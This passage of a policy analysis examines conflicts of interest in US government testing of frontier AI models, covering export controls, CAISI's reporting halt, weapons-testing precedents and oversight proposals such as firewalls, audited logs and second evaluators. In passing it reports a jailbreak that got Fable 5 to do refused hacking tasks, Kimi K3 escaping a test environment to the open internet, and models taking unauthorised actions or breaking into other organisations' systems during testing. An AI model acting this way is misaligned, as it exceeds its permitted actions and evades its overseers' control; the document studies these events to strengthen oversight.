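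Anthropic's records could settle part of this. If agencies were getting slow service in April, or Anthropic was rationing Mythos, the concern about capacity was real, though it was still partly about the government's own supply. If there was plenty of capacity, the remaining explanations would be security or a wish for exclusive use. The names of the 70 companies could help distinguish between these, because officials concerned about security should have objected to badly protected companies and accepted well-protected ones.

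The objection didn't last long. By 2 June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as officials had opposed five weeks earlier. Defense One reports that the organisations were in more than 15 countries and that the expansion followed weeks of work with the government and others. Unless the vetting or the safeguards improved a great deal in those weeks, it's hard to see why adding 70 companies was too dangerous in April but adding 150 organisations was acceptable in June. The timing fits a temporary shortage of computing power better than a lasting security concern.

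### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government took its most drastic step ten days after that expansion, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

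The department cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was. Reports then emerged that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic answered that other public models could already do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely.

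One rival explanation is that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic. Another is that a competitor used the government against Anthropic. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Amazon develops its own models and could gain if a rival's best product disappeared. This is the closest thing in the public record to evidence that industry action changed policy.

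The episode still isn't much evidence of capture. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so the shutdown would have cost Amazon money. And a responsible company should tell the government about a dangerous flaw. Nobody has reported that Amazon asked for export controls, or that Bessent would have ignored the same warning from a university.

The suspension is hard to explain as an agency protecting its own tool, because it cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. One person told Defense One that some analysts heard on a Friday that their access would end. If Commerce had been following the NSA's wishes, it would presumably have written an exemption first. But because Commerce made the decision, the suspension is little evidence of what the NSA would do if its own test threatened its access.

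Running Amazon's jailbreak on the other leading models that were public on 12 June could help separate the explanations. If those models gave equally useful help and Commerce left them alone, the jailbreak alone wouldn't explain why Commerce singled out Anthropic. If Fable 5 was much more useful to an attacker, the official reason would be more credible. Messages from the hours before the order would show whether officials had asked for a narrower fix. A written risk assessment from before the order would also help, if one exists.

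Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organisations. Looking for risks and reporting malicious activity address the stated problem. Coordination on future models goes further, because it could give officials influence over products before they have found any fault with them. The government didn't publish the agreement, so it's unclear how much influence officials would have.

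In their August letter, the five senators asked how the administration tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether a company can appeal. They also asked about any model changes that officials informally requested while a company faced possible export controls. If officials made such requests, the records would be strong evidence of pressure, although a request for better safeguards could still have been in the public interest.

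### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" for users, who had been expecting an open one. The government allowed a broad release 12 days later, on 8 July.

Officials cited national security as the reason for their request, but published no test results. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI complied because of what had just happened to Anthropic. That would not explain why officials made the request. They may have had a real concern about the model's hacking ability. They may also have wanted to look even-handed after shutting down a competitor's models, or to give selected organisations a head start.

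The important evidence is what changed during the 12 days, when CAISI carried out more tests. The delay had a safety purpose if CAISI found a problem and OpenAI fixed it, or if the tests ruled out a specific danger. It would be harder to justify if the model and its safeguards were the same on 8 July as on 26 June and the new tests only repeated the old ones.

The GPT-5.6 case weakens the idea that the June decisions were only about punishing Anthropic, because officials also restricted OpenAI's model even though OpenAI had better relations with the administration. Officials made a request to OpenAI before launch, but gave Anthropic a 90-minute order after launch. If they really had begged Anthropic for hours before issuing the order, part of that difference came from how the companies responded.

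It also makes capture by the leading developers look less likely. Some people close to the industry were furious. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Sacks, who had by then stepped back from his White House role, warned that America would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", and that one venture capitalist called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. An industry that controlled its regulator would probably not have chosen this outcome. The article also quotes investors and executives who wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions, and such rules might later benefit established companies.

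### The halt to CAISI's public reports

The public could at least see the decisions about access, but in early June officials reduced what it could learn from testing. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo, summarising that report, says that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials, and that the instruction came amid concern about models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and share its results inside the government.

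The instruction may have been meant to keep dangerous details secret, which is a reasonable aim. It may instead have come from the contest over who would control AI testing. Cairncross's office gained influence from the executive order, and some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If CAISI couldn't publish, it would have a harder time showing that it was doing that work well. The instruction might also have protected American developers from embarrassing results, but no developer is reported to have asked for it.

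In his 26 June letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish, Budd (2026), a Republican, argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's public comparisons had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The letter is evidence that the reported halt worried people in the president's party, but Budd added no facts to those in the Journal's article.

CAISI has since resumed publishing some kinds of work:

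| Published | Work | Findings about named American models? |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2026 | CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | American models used for comparison |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 | No, American results are pooled |
| 28 October | DualChem, which its partner Scale published | Scale tested about 30 frontier models |
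| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users | No, it covers methods |

The November draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened to public comment, is a real improvement because outsiders can criticise the methods, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous. ABC News was therefore slightly too sweeping when it carried a report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre's findings on new American models are the main thing missing.

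That gap biases what the public sees, even if every published result is accurate. Someone who read only CAISI's reports would learn a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese models and almost nothing about those of American ones. The pattern began before the June instruction. In 2024, under its old name, CAISI published tests it ran jointly with Britain on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But its best-known report under the Trump administration, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that the Chinese developer's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

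One innocent reason for the pattern is that American developers share unreleased models in confidence, while anyone can test an open Chinese model without its developer's permission. Concern about misuse is a less convincing reason, because the Kimi K3 report gave detailed hacking scores for a model that its developer was about to let anyone download. Officials evidently didn't think such scores were too dangerous to publish.

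Protecting American companies doesn't explain everything either. In a letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. CAISI was supposed to study both under the president's own AI plan. Leaving those results out spared Chinese developers, rather than American ones, some embarrassment.

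CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, held the job for four days in April before the administration pushed him out. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The apparent problem was political pressure to remove a regulator, although hiring one from the industry is a classic warning sign of capture. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. In his letter, Khanna wrote in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him, so it is unclear why he left.

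CAISI may simply be unable to publish much, since it has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that its closer ties to the White House will lead officials to alter or tone down its findings in deference to the industry. That could happen, but it is a prediction, like the one in Olney's letter.

### Comparing published findings on the same models

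A biased finding would be easiest to spot if several organisations had tested the same model and one got a suspiciously convenient result. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allows the best comparison so far. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the leading American models at hacking. In the 32-step simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

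That result suited Washington, which was arguing that America had a secure lead. It also seems to conflict with two private evaluations, reported by Axios in late June, that found Chinese models had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. But those evaluations came out before Kimi K3, so they must have covered other models. They may also have tested the American models as ordinary customers get them, whereas AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Without safeguards, an American model could be much better at hacking than a Chinese one, yet still be no more useful to customers if its safeguards make it refuse their requests.

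The joint report pools results for the leading American models, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* compares the model with named competitors, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Pooling hides whether one company's model did much worse than another's. A tester might pool results to protect a favoured developer, or to respect confidential agreements. Moonshot's own results don't settle the question of bias.

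There are good reasons to trust the main finding about Kimi K3. Carnegie Mellon University developed and published the test that uses the Chrome flaws, so other researchers can repeat it. UK AISI and CAISI warned that their overall score for Kimi K3 was less certain than the scores for other models because it came from that one test. They also reported that the model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, a result that a tester trying to make it look weak might have left out. Their criticism of its safeguards is also consistent with an August report by outside researchers that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

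British involvement is only a partial check on American bias, because AISI and CAISI wrote the report together and AISI also needs access to American models. Separate reports would have been more informative. The same is true of GLM-5.2. CAISI found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did, but that the model was potentially harder to jailbreak or hijack than other open Chinese models. This mixed verdict is mildly reassuring, because crude propaganda would have been more negative.

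There are almost no published test results to compare for the American models at the centre of this dispute. AISI published a count of unauthorised actions, nearly all by Mythos 5 and the rest by GPT-5.6 Sol. But Nolan notes that they came from a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents, so the count doesn't show how much worse Mythos 5 behaved. GitHub, the code-hosting site where some of this happened, confirmed that the activity broke its rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each disclosed that one of their models broke into another organisation's systems during testing. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its broad release, and the NSA has used Mythos for months, but neither has published results that can be compared with AISI's.

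## Has splitting testing from use worked in other agencies?

When an agency's duties conflict, the US government has sometimes given one of them to a separate office or agency. The closest precedent for AI testing is the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, which made tests more realistic after a poor start but lost most of its staff in 2025. A presidential panel also proposed splitting the NSA, but the agency merged its spying and defensive divisions instead. Splitting the agencies that oversaw nuclear power and offshore drilling removed an obvious conflict but did not quickly produce strong regulators.

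### An outside check on weapons tests

Before a new weapon goes into full production, ordinary troops try it out under realistic conditions in what the Pentagon calls operational testing. In the early 1980s, the armed services ran these tests on weapons they had spent years developing and wanted to field, and the officials who oversaw the tests belonged to the part of the Pentagon that developed and bought weapons. In 1983 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that tests involving several services used unrealistic conditions. In later testimony, GAO said it had thought this might be partly because the test programme came under the official in charge of research and engineering.

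That year, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in response to reports that conflicts of interest were letting poor weapons through. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

The services still run the tests, but GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) explains that DOT&E must approve their plans and draws its own conclusions from the results. Before full production, DOT&E tells the Defense Secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* provision, the president must choose a civilian director without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The president can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons.

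The services had a conflict much like the NSA's, since they tested tools they wanted to use. But troops suffer if a weapon doesn't work, so at least some people in each service want an honest test. NSA analysts also want to know whether a model can hack, but their work depends much less on whether the model would be dangerous in other people's hands. So the NSA may have less internal pressure for honest testing than the services did.

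### Independence took years to matter

At first, DOT&E was about as lenient as the people it was supposed to check. It was understaffed and had no permanent director until April 1985. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six major weapons and found incomplete or inaccurate statements in every DOT&E report to Congress that it reviewed. The errors consistently made the tests and the weapons look better than they were. In three of the six production decisions, GAO found no sign that the office had done anything but support the decision.

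GAO thought the 1983 law was adequate and wanted officials to carry it out better. It didn't establish why the errors all ran in the same direction. DOT&E had no weapon of its own to defend, but it relied on the services' tests and belonged to the same department as the services, which may have been enough to cause this pattern.

By 1997 the office was much tougher. GAO studied 13 weapons and found that DOT&E consistently pushed for more testing, while the services wanted less. Some of the tests it insisted on found serious faults:

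- DOT&E made soldiers carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a design fault, which the Army corrected.
- The Air Force wanted to put off a large parachute drop from its C-17 transport plane until after the decision on full production. DOT&E insisted on the drop, and testers found that turbulence behind planes in close formation could make parachutes collapse.

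DOT&E also interpreted results differently. The Army's testers judged the M1A2 tank suitable for combat, but DOT&E found it unreliable and unsafe, because its turret moved without a command and its machine gun could fire by accident. Fixing this took design changes and two more rounds of testing. When terrain blocked the radar's view during tests of Joint STARS, a radar plane that tracks vehicles on the ground, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report". DOT&E objected that the crew hadn't been able to see anything. An AI evaluator who stops a test too early could make the same mistake.

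The services' own testers mostly supported DOT&E. They told GAO that it was easier to voice unpopular views when the office backed them, so an outside check can also help honest people inside the organisation.

GAO chose the 13 weapons by judgement and had no comparison group of weapons that DOT&E didn't oversee. Even so, the examples are fairly convincing. In the C-17 case, DOT&E demanded a test that the service didn't want yet, and the test found a problem that could have killed paratroopers.

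DOT&E can't stop production, though. Officials approved the M1A2, the C-17 and Joint STARS for full production despite DOT&E's unfavourable reports. Joint STARS had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria, and the other 53 needed more testing.

GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined programme managers' longstanding complaint that DOT&E wastes time and money. The military services reported significant disputes with DOT&E in 42 (about 9%) of the 454 programmes it oversaw from 2010 to 2014. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and thought DOT&E generally had valid concerns in all of them. Three of the ten had considerable effects on cost or schedule, and two of those involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs.

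This is good evidence that independent oversight needn't cause long delays by the standards of weapons programmes, which take years. It's less reassuring for AI, because a two-month delay that would hardly matter to the Navy when building a destroyer would be longer than the 30-day window.

### The 2025 cuts

In 1994 the Pentagon asked Congress to reduce DOT&E's authority, and Congress didn't agree. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth achieved much the same thing without Congress by cutting the office's staff. It had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended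 its contractor support within seven days.

In his memo, Hegseth said the reason for the reorganisation was that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. By May 2026, the Pentagon had given GAO no analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats.

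GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity. The remaining staff took on more programmes, some of them in fields they didn't know well. They lost access to test data for about two months because the contract for managing it had stopped. The office also had fewer secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified weapons.

The cuts also removed nearly all the office's senior executives. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals when they dealt with the services. Their more junior replacements may find it harder to tell a general that a test was inadequate.

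DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellations, and DOT&E removed others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight. GAO's published figures don't separate these groups. Staff feared that the services could avoid tests by using a fast-track route for buying weapons. Only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using that route were on DOT&E's list in February 2026.

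The workload figures are less dramatic over a longer period:

| Date | Posts | Programmes overseen | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 48 | 186 | 3.9 |
| 1997 | 41 | 219 | 5.3 |
| Before the 2025 cuts | 126 | 265 | 2.1 |
| June 2025 | 30 | 173 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 45 | 173 | 3.8 |

In January 2026, GAO counted 45 civilian posts at DOT&E, and each post covered fewer programmes than in 1997, when the office was working fairly well. So the number of staff doesn't by itself prove that DOT&E can't do its job. But the figures aren't fully comparable, because those from the 1990s leave out staff who tested how well weapons withstand live fire, and the later ones leave out military staff. The figures also don't show how much experience the office lost. Its cyber team had recovered to nine posts, one fewer than before the cuts, but staff still reported a lack of expertise in electronic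 warfare.

GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. As Military Times noted, this was a risk and not a confirmed failure. Faults that the smaller staff missed might go unnoticed for years.

The public has also lost access to the office's findings. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), dated March, maintained that the office had continued its independent evaluations, but by 31 July all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

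Congress has had limited success in reversing this. It passed a law requiring the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties, but the Democrats argued in their letter that the Pentagon wasn't complying. DOT&E also missed a 60-day deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. CAISI would be even easier to cut because it has no statute of its own.

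### The NSA merged instead of splitting

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, President Barack Obama appointed five outside experts to review American surveillance. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), recommended that the NSA concentrate on foreign intelligence and that its defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, become a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also recommended that different people lead the NSA and US Cyber Command.

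One of their reasons was that armies, terrorists and ordinary people had come to use the same devices, software and networks. When the Soviet Union had its own communications systems, the NSA could attack them without making Americans less safe. By 2013, a weakness that helped the NSA spy could also expose American companies, and defending civilian networks had become much more important.

The group also discussed the conflict inside the agency. Staff who have found a way into a system may not want anyone to patch it. Senior managers notice a successful break-in because it produces new intelligence, while good defensive work is mostly uneventful. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's crowding-out problem. The group accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other and wanted them to keep sharing information after a split.

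Obama left the directorate in the NSA and kept one person in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command. In February 2016, the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced a reorganisation called NSA21. It merged the defensive directorate with the signals intelligence directorate, which handled hacking and eavesdropping, to form a single directorate of operations. Rogers complained that the agency had "built walls of granite between them", as Fortune (2016) reported. The merger was meant to let people who understood attacks work directly with people who had to stop them.

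Curtis Dukes, the head of the defensive directorate, assured reporters that "the mission will continue", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. Critics doubted this, and emptywheel's blog post *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016) also objected that such an important choice shouldn't go ahead mostly in secret, with only Congress's intelligence committees reviewing it.

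The NSA expected the reorganisation to take two years (Volz, 2016, *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations*). In October 2019, soon after that period ended, a new director, General Paul Nakasone, set up a Cybersecurity Directorate. The agency said the directorate would reinvigorate the defensive mission and make it easier to share threat intelligence with companies and other agencies. This gave defence its own leader and public identity again. But Nakasone also wanted the directorate to work closely with the NSA's intelligence staff, and both remained under him, so it was not the separate agency that the review group had proposed.

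It's hard to tell whether the 2016 merger damaged defence or the 2019 change repaired it. The new directorate published many warnings about foreign hackers, and the NSA announced the Windows flaw in January 2020, within four months of the directorate's start. That was a visible change in behaviour, but a fair test would require comparing the share of flaws the agency disclosed before and after each reorganisation, and those figures are secret. The quick return to a defensive directorate suggests that the merger had made the mission harder to see from outside, though new directors often reorganise agencies for other reasons.

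### Nuclear power and offshore drilling

The Atomic Energy Commission had an even plainer conflict. A 1954 law made it responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping reactors safe. By the early 1970s, critics thought it was putting promotion ahead of safety. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted its standards for the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown.

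Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and development. Four years after the regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the regulator had kept some of the old promotional attitude and had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. Most of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission, which may help explain the finding.

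The problem had still not fully gone away by 2001. Late that year, the regulator let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio keep running for several weeks past the date by which its staff had wanted an inspection. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the decision was strongly influenced by a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The 1974 split had done nothing about pressure from the company's finances.

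The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission investigated and found that the service had put revenue ahead of safety. By October 2011, the department had split the service into three separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

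In 2016, almost six years after the explosion, GAO reported that the safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement, and that it still relied on investigation procedures from before the disaster. The bureau also struggled to hire and keep engineers because oil companies paid much more, and reorganising the service didn't increase the supply of engineers or close the pay gap.

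It's difficult to tell from these two cases whether the splits helped, because nobody can observe what the undivided agencies would have done. Both regulators adopted stricter rules after the accidents, but public alarm could have produced stricter rules without a split.

### What a separate tester needs

Biber's 2009 article on agencies with several goals describes splitting an agency as only a partial remedy, because the goals still conflict when they belong to two agencies, and somebody has to choose between them. It also considers leaving the main job where it is and giving a second agency the right to comment on the first agency's decisions or restrict them. Federal wildlife agencies have a role like this when another agency's project threatens an endangered species. DOT&E's role is similar, since it checks the tests that the services run.

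This arrangement loses less expertise than a full split because the Army keeps testers who know its tanks, and DOT&E doesn't have to replace them all. If the NSA's hackers and defenders had moved into separate agencies, each side would have needed a new way to learn from the other. A separate AI tester would also need a new way to learn from the agency that uses the model.

An overseer still needs enough experts to recognise a bad test and a way to get the evidence. GAO found that the services cooperate with DOT&E mainly because they can't proceed until it approves their test plans. But legal authority isn't enough if somebody else controls the computers, and DOT&E went two months without data in 2025 for that reason.

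It is easiest to starve a new body of resources when it reports to an official who dislikes its findings or regards its work as a delay. DOT&E could complain to Congress about a weapon, but the Defense Secretary still controlled its staffing. The nuclear regulator had a different problem. Its staff brought their old attitudes with them, and the industry's costs still influenced them. More money would help with a lack of resources but might do little to change those attitudes or the influence of industry costs.

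Close cooperation can weaken testers' independence too. In 1995 the Pentagon began putting DOT&E staff on the teams that developed weapons, so they could raise testing problems early. The Pentagon's inspector general later recommended that they attend without a vote, to protect their independence. Even without a vote, staff can find it hard to keep objecting to colleagues over several years. One DOT&E officer told GAO about being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people trying to reach a consensus.

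## What rules could limit the conflict?

The government could limit the conflict without splitting the NSA, either by moving the testing elsewhere or by keeping it at the NSA and controlling what else the agency does with a model. An agency could get around any of these rules, most easily by obtaining a model another way. A rule that covered only the 30-day window would not have applied to the NSA's use of Mythos, which it got through separate arrangements with Anthropic. To work, a rule has to cover every unreleased model an agency holds.

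### Give the testing to a civilian agency

Moving the tests to CAISI would address the most basic problem, which is that the people judging a model also want to use it. CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that many people rate its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

CAISI would mainly need more money. It has about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The draft Great American AI Act would have given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). CAISI would also need more secure rooms and cleared staff, although its agreements with developers already support classified testing, according to ExecutiveGov.

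Officials could ignore a civilian evaluator. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but Transformer found that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision. To prevent this, Congress could require the NSA director to explain in writing any designation that contradicts CAISI's findings. A civilian evaluator that borrows staff from the NSA could also take on the NSA's conflict of interest.

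Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of Commerce, because that department's main job is to promote economic growth. They have discussed the Departments of Energy, State and War as alternatives. The Department of War includes the NSA, so moving CAISI there would put the tester and the user under the same Secretary.

### Keep testers and users apart inside one agency

A firewall would leave both jobs at the NSA but give them to teams that share no staff, information or chain of command. It would protect evaluators from pressure by colleagues who want a particular result. Griffin and Tang's study of credit ratings suggests that this can help, since two teams at the same rating agency reached different judgements about the same investments.

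If the NSA separated its testers from its operators, it would need two sets of scarce specialists, and the testers would have less contact with the people who know best how to get results from a model. A one-way firewall would avoid some of that loss. Operators could give testers their software tools and techniques, but testers couldn't share the model or their results with operators.

Even a perfect firewall between the teams would leave the NSA director with a conflict of interest, because the director both commands the hackers and designates covered models. President Trump could fix this by giving the power to designate models to someone else, such as the National Cyber Director. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the firewall was working, because a breach might be just an informal conversation.

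### Record the findings before anyone uses the model

Another option is to require an agency to finish evaluating a model before using it operationally. Hacking specialists would then spend the testing period on testing, and nobody could soften a finding after coming to rely on the model.

This wouldn't remove the agency's interest in the result, because staff can want a model they haven't used yet. The rule would work better if the agency's access during the window didn't depend on the finding. If its defensive teams got the model on day 15 whatever the report found, evaluators would have less reason to worry about losing access.

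The evaluators could easily give an outside office, such as GAO, a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of their report. Anyone with the hash could later check whether the NSA had altered the report. Evaluators should still be able to add dated notes, because operational use may reveal dangers that the tests missed.

The lock's main drawback is that it causes delay, and the easiest way to evade it is to call operational work a test. Evaluators could make that harder by listing their targets before they start and treating everything else as operational use. The lock also has to apply before the 30 days begin, because officials may already have worked with the model while deciding whether it was covered.

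### Log every use and let outsiders read the logs

If the access logs in the White House framework also recorded each prompt, target and result, an auditor could check whether an agency had used the model offensively or kept quiet about a flaw.

An auditor couldn't read the log of every session. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 sessions and the auditor reads 300 at random. If 100 sessions broke the rules, the auditor has about a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. If only five did, the chance is about 14%. Random audits are good at catching routine misuse but would probably miss a single secret operation, unless the auditor also searched the logs for suspicious targets.

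The logs would contain working exploits and the names of foreign targets, so a thief would want them as much as the model. An agency could also avoid logging by copying the model's output to another system and continuing the work there. Developers could help detect missing records without learning any secrets. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could count the tokens the agency used and give the total to the auditor, who would compare it with the logs. A copy of the model inside a government system would need a token counter that the agency couldn't change.

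### Set a deadline for reporting flaws

A deadline would address the risk that an agency keeps the flaws it finds secret. Disputes in the equities process can outlast the pre-release access window, so a stricter rule would give the agency seven days from the first log entry to tell the software's maker about a flaw, unless the equities board had voted for an exception by then. The board would have to meet weekly while a window was open, and access agreements would have to state that flaws in other companies' software are not confidential.

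The intelligence side would lose flaws it could have used. Makers might also receive more reports than they could handle, many of them wrong. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, cites research in which similar models found almost every real bug but also reported plausible flaws in correct code. Agencies would have to confirm each flaw before reporting it, which would use up some of the seven days.

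An analyst who notices code that may contain a flaw could evade the deadline by stopping before the model confirms the flaw and returning to the code after the window closes. An auditor might spot the repeated search in the logs, but only if the rules let the auditor see what the agency did later.

### Send each model to a second evaluator

Random assignment and repeat measurements helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. A similar rule for AI models would have a second evaluator repeat the important tests without seeing the first evaluator's results. This would expose selective testing and biased interpretation better than a review of the final report.

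The second evaluator would have to check most models. Suppose that skewing a finding is worth 20 units to an agency and that a second evaluator notices half of all skewed findings. If the evaluator tests one model in five, the chance of exposure is 10%, so the penalty has to exceed 200 units to deter the agency. If the evaluator tests every model, the chance is 50% and the penalty only has to exceed 40 units. Only a handful of frontier models come out each year, so testing them all is affordable. Assigning the second evaluator at random would prevent the agency from choosing a friendly one.

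A second evaluator could check the first agency's work, but few organisations have both the skills and the security clearances to do so. The first agency could also undermine the check by giving the second evaluator a smaller computing budget or an older version of the model, so both should get access directly from the developer.

### Publish the findings and keep the rest in an annex

None of these checks would let the public judge the agency's work. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office, five senators asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Test results could follow the same format. The public part would include the verdict, the computing budget, the second evaluator's view, and the number of flaws found and reported. The annex would contain the benchmark, the exploits, and any classified targets.

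Schneier and Lie want companies to disclose overall performance figures too. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings 89% of the time, but it didn't say how often the model raised false alarms. An agency could also publish only the figures that suit it, so officials should set the reporting format before testing starts.

Publication might discourage developers from volunteering models, and it could tell attackers which models are worth stealing. The bigger practical risk is that officials move everything into the annex. They could also stop publishing, as they did with CAISI's reports in June. A publication date set by law would make either move easier to notice.

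### Could federally funded research centres do the testing?

On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists published the most detailed plan for outside assessors. In it, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes assigning the tests to federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that do specialised work for the government. Liu names four: the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

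The full text appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* and has five steps:

1. The officials named in the June order write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Pentagon assigns the test to a centre, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
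4. It sends a classified report to its sponsor. For each standard, the report says that the model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or is "undetermined".
5. The NSA director uses the report to decide whether the model is covered.

Liu takes this arrangement from FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services. In FedRAMP, independent assessors document how secure a service is, but a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

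The plan would cost about $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the later cost would be roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The plan would need 38 to 58 staff-years of work, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Pentagon assign to such centres. Liu calls the staffing estimate very general and says the Pentagon and the centres would have to make a firm cost estimate.

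The centres are well protected against influence from AI developers because their agreements restrict outside work, so a developer couldn't reward a lenient report with a contract. The plan would also leave a written record that the NSA director would have to overrule openly, at least in front of others with clearance. The NSA wouldn't need its own copy of a model to have it scored.

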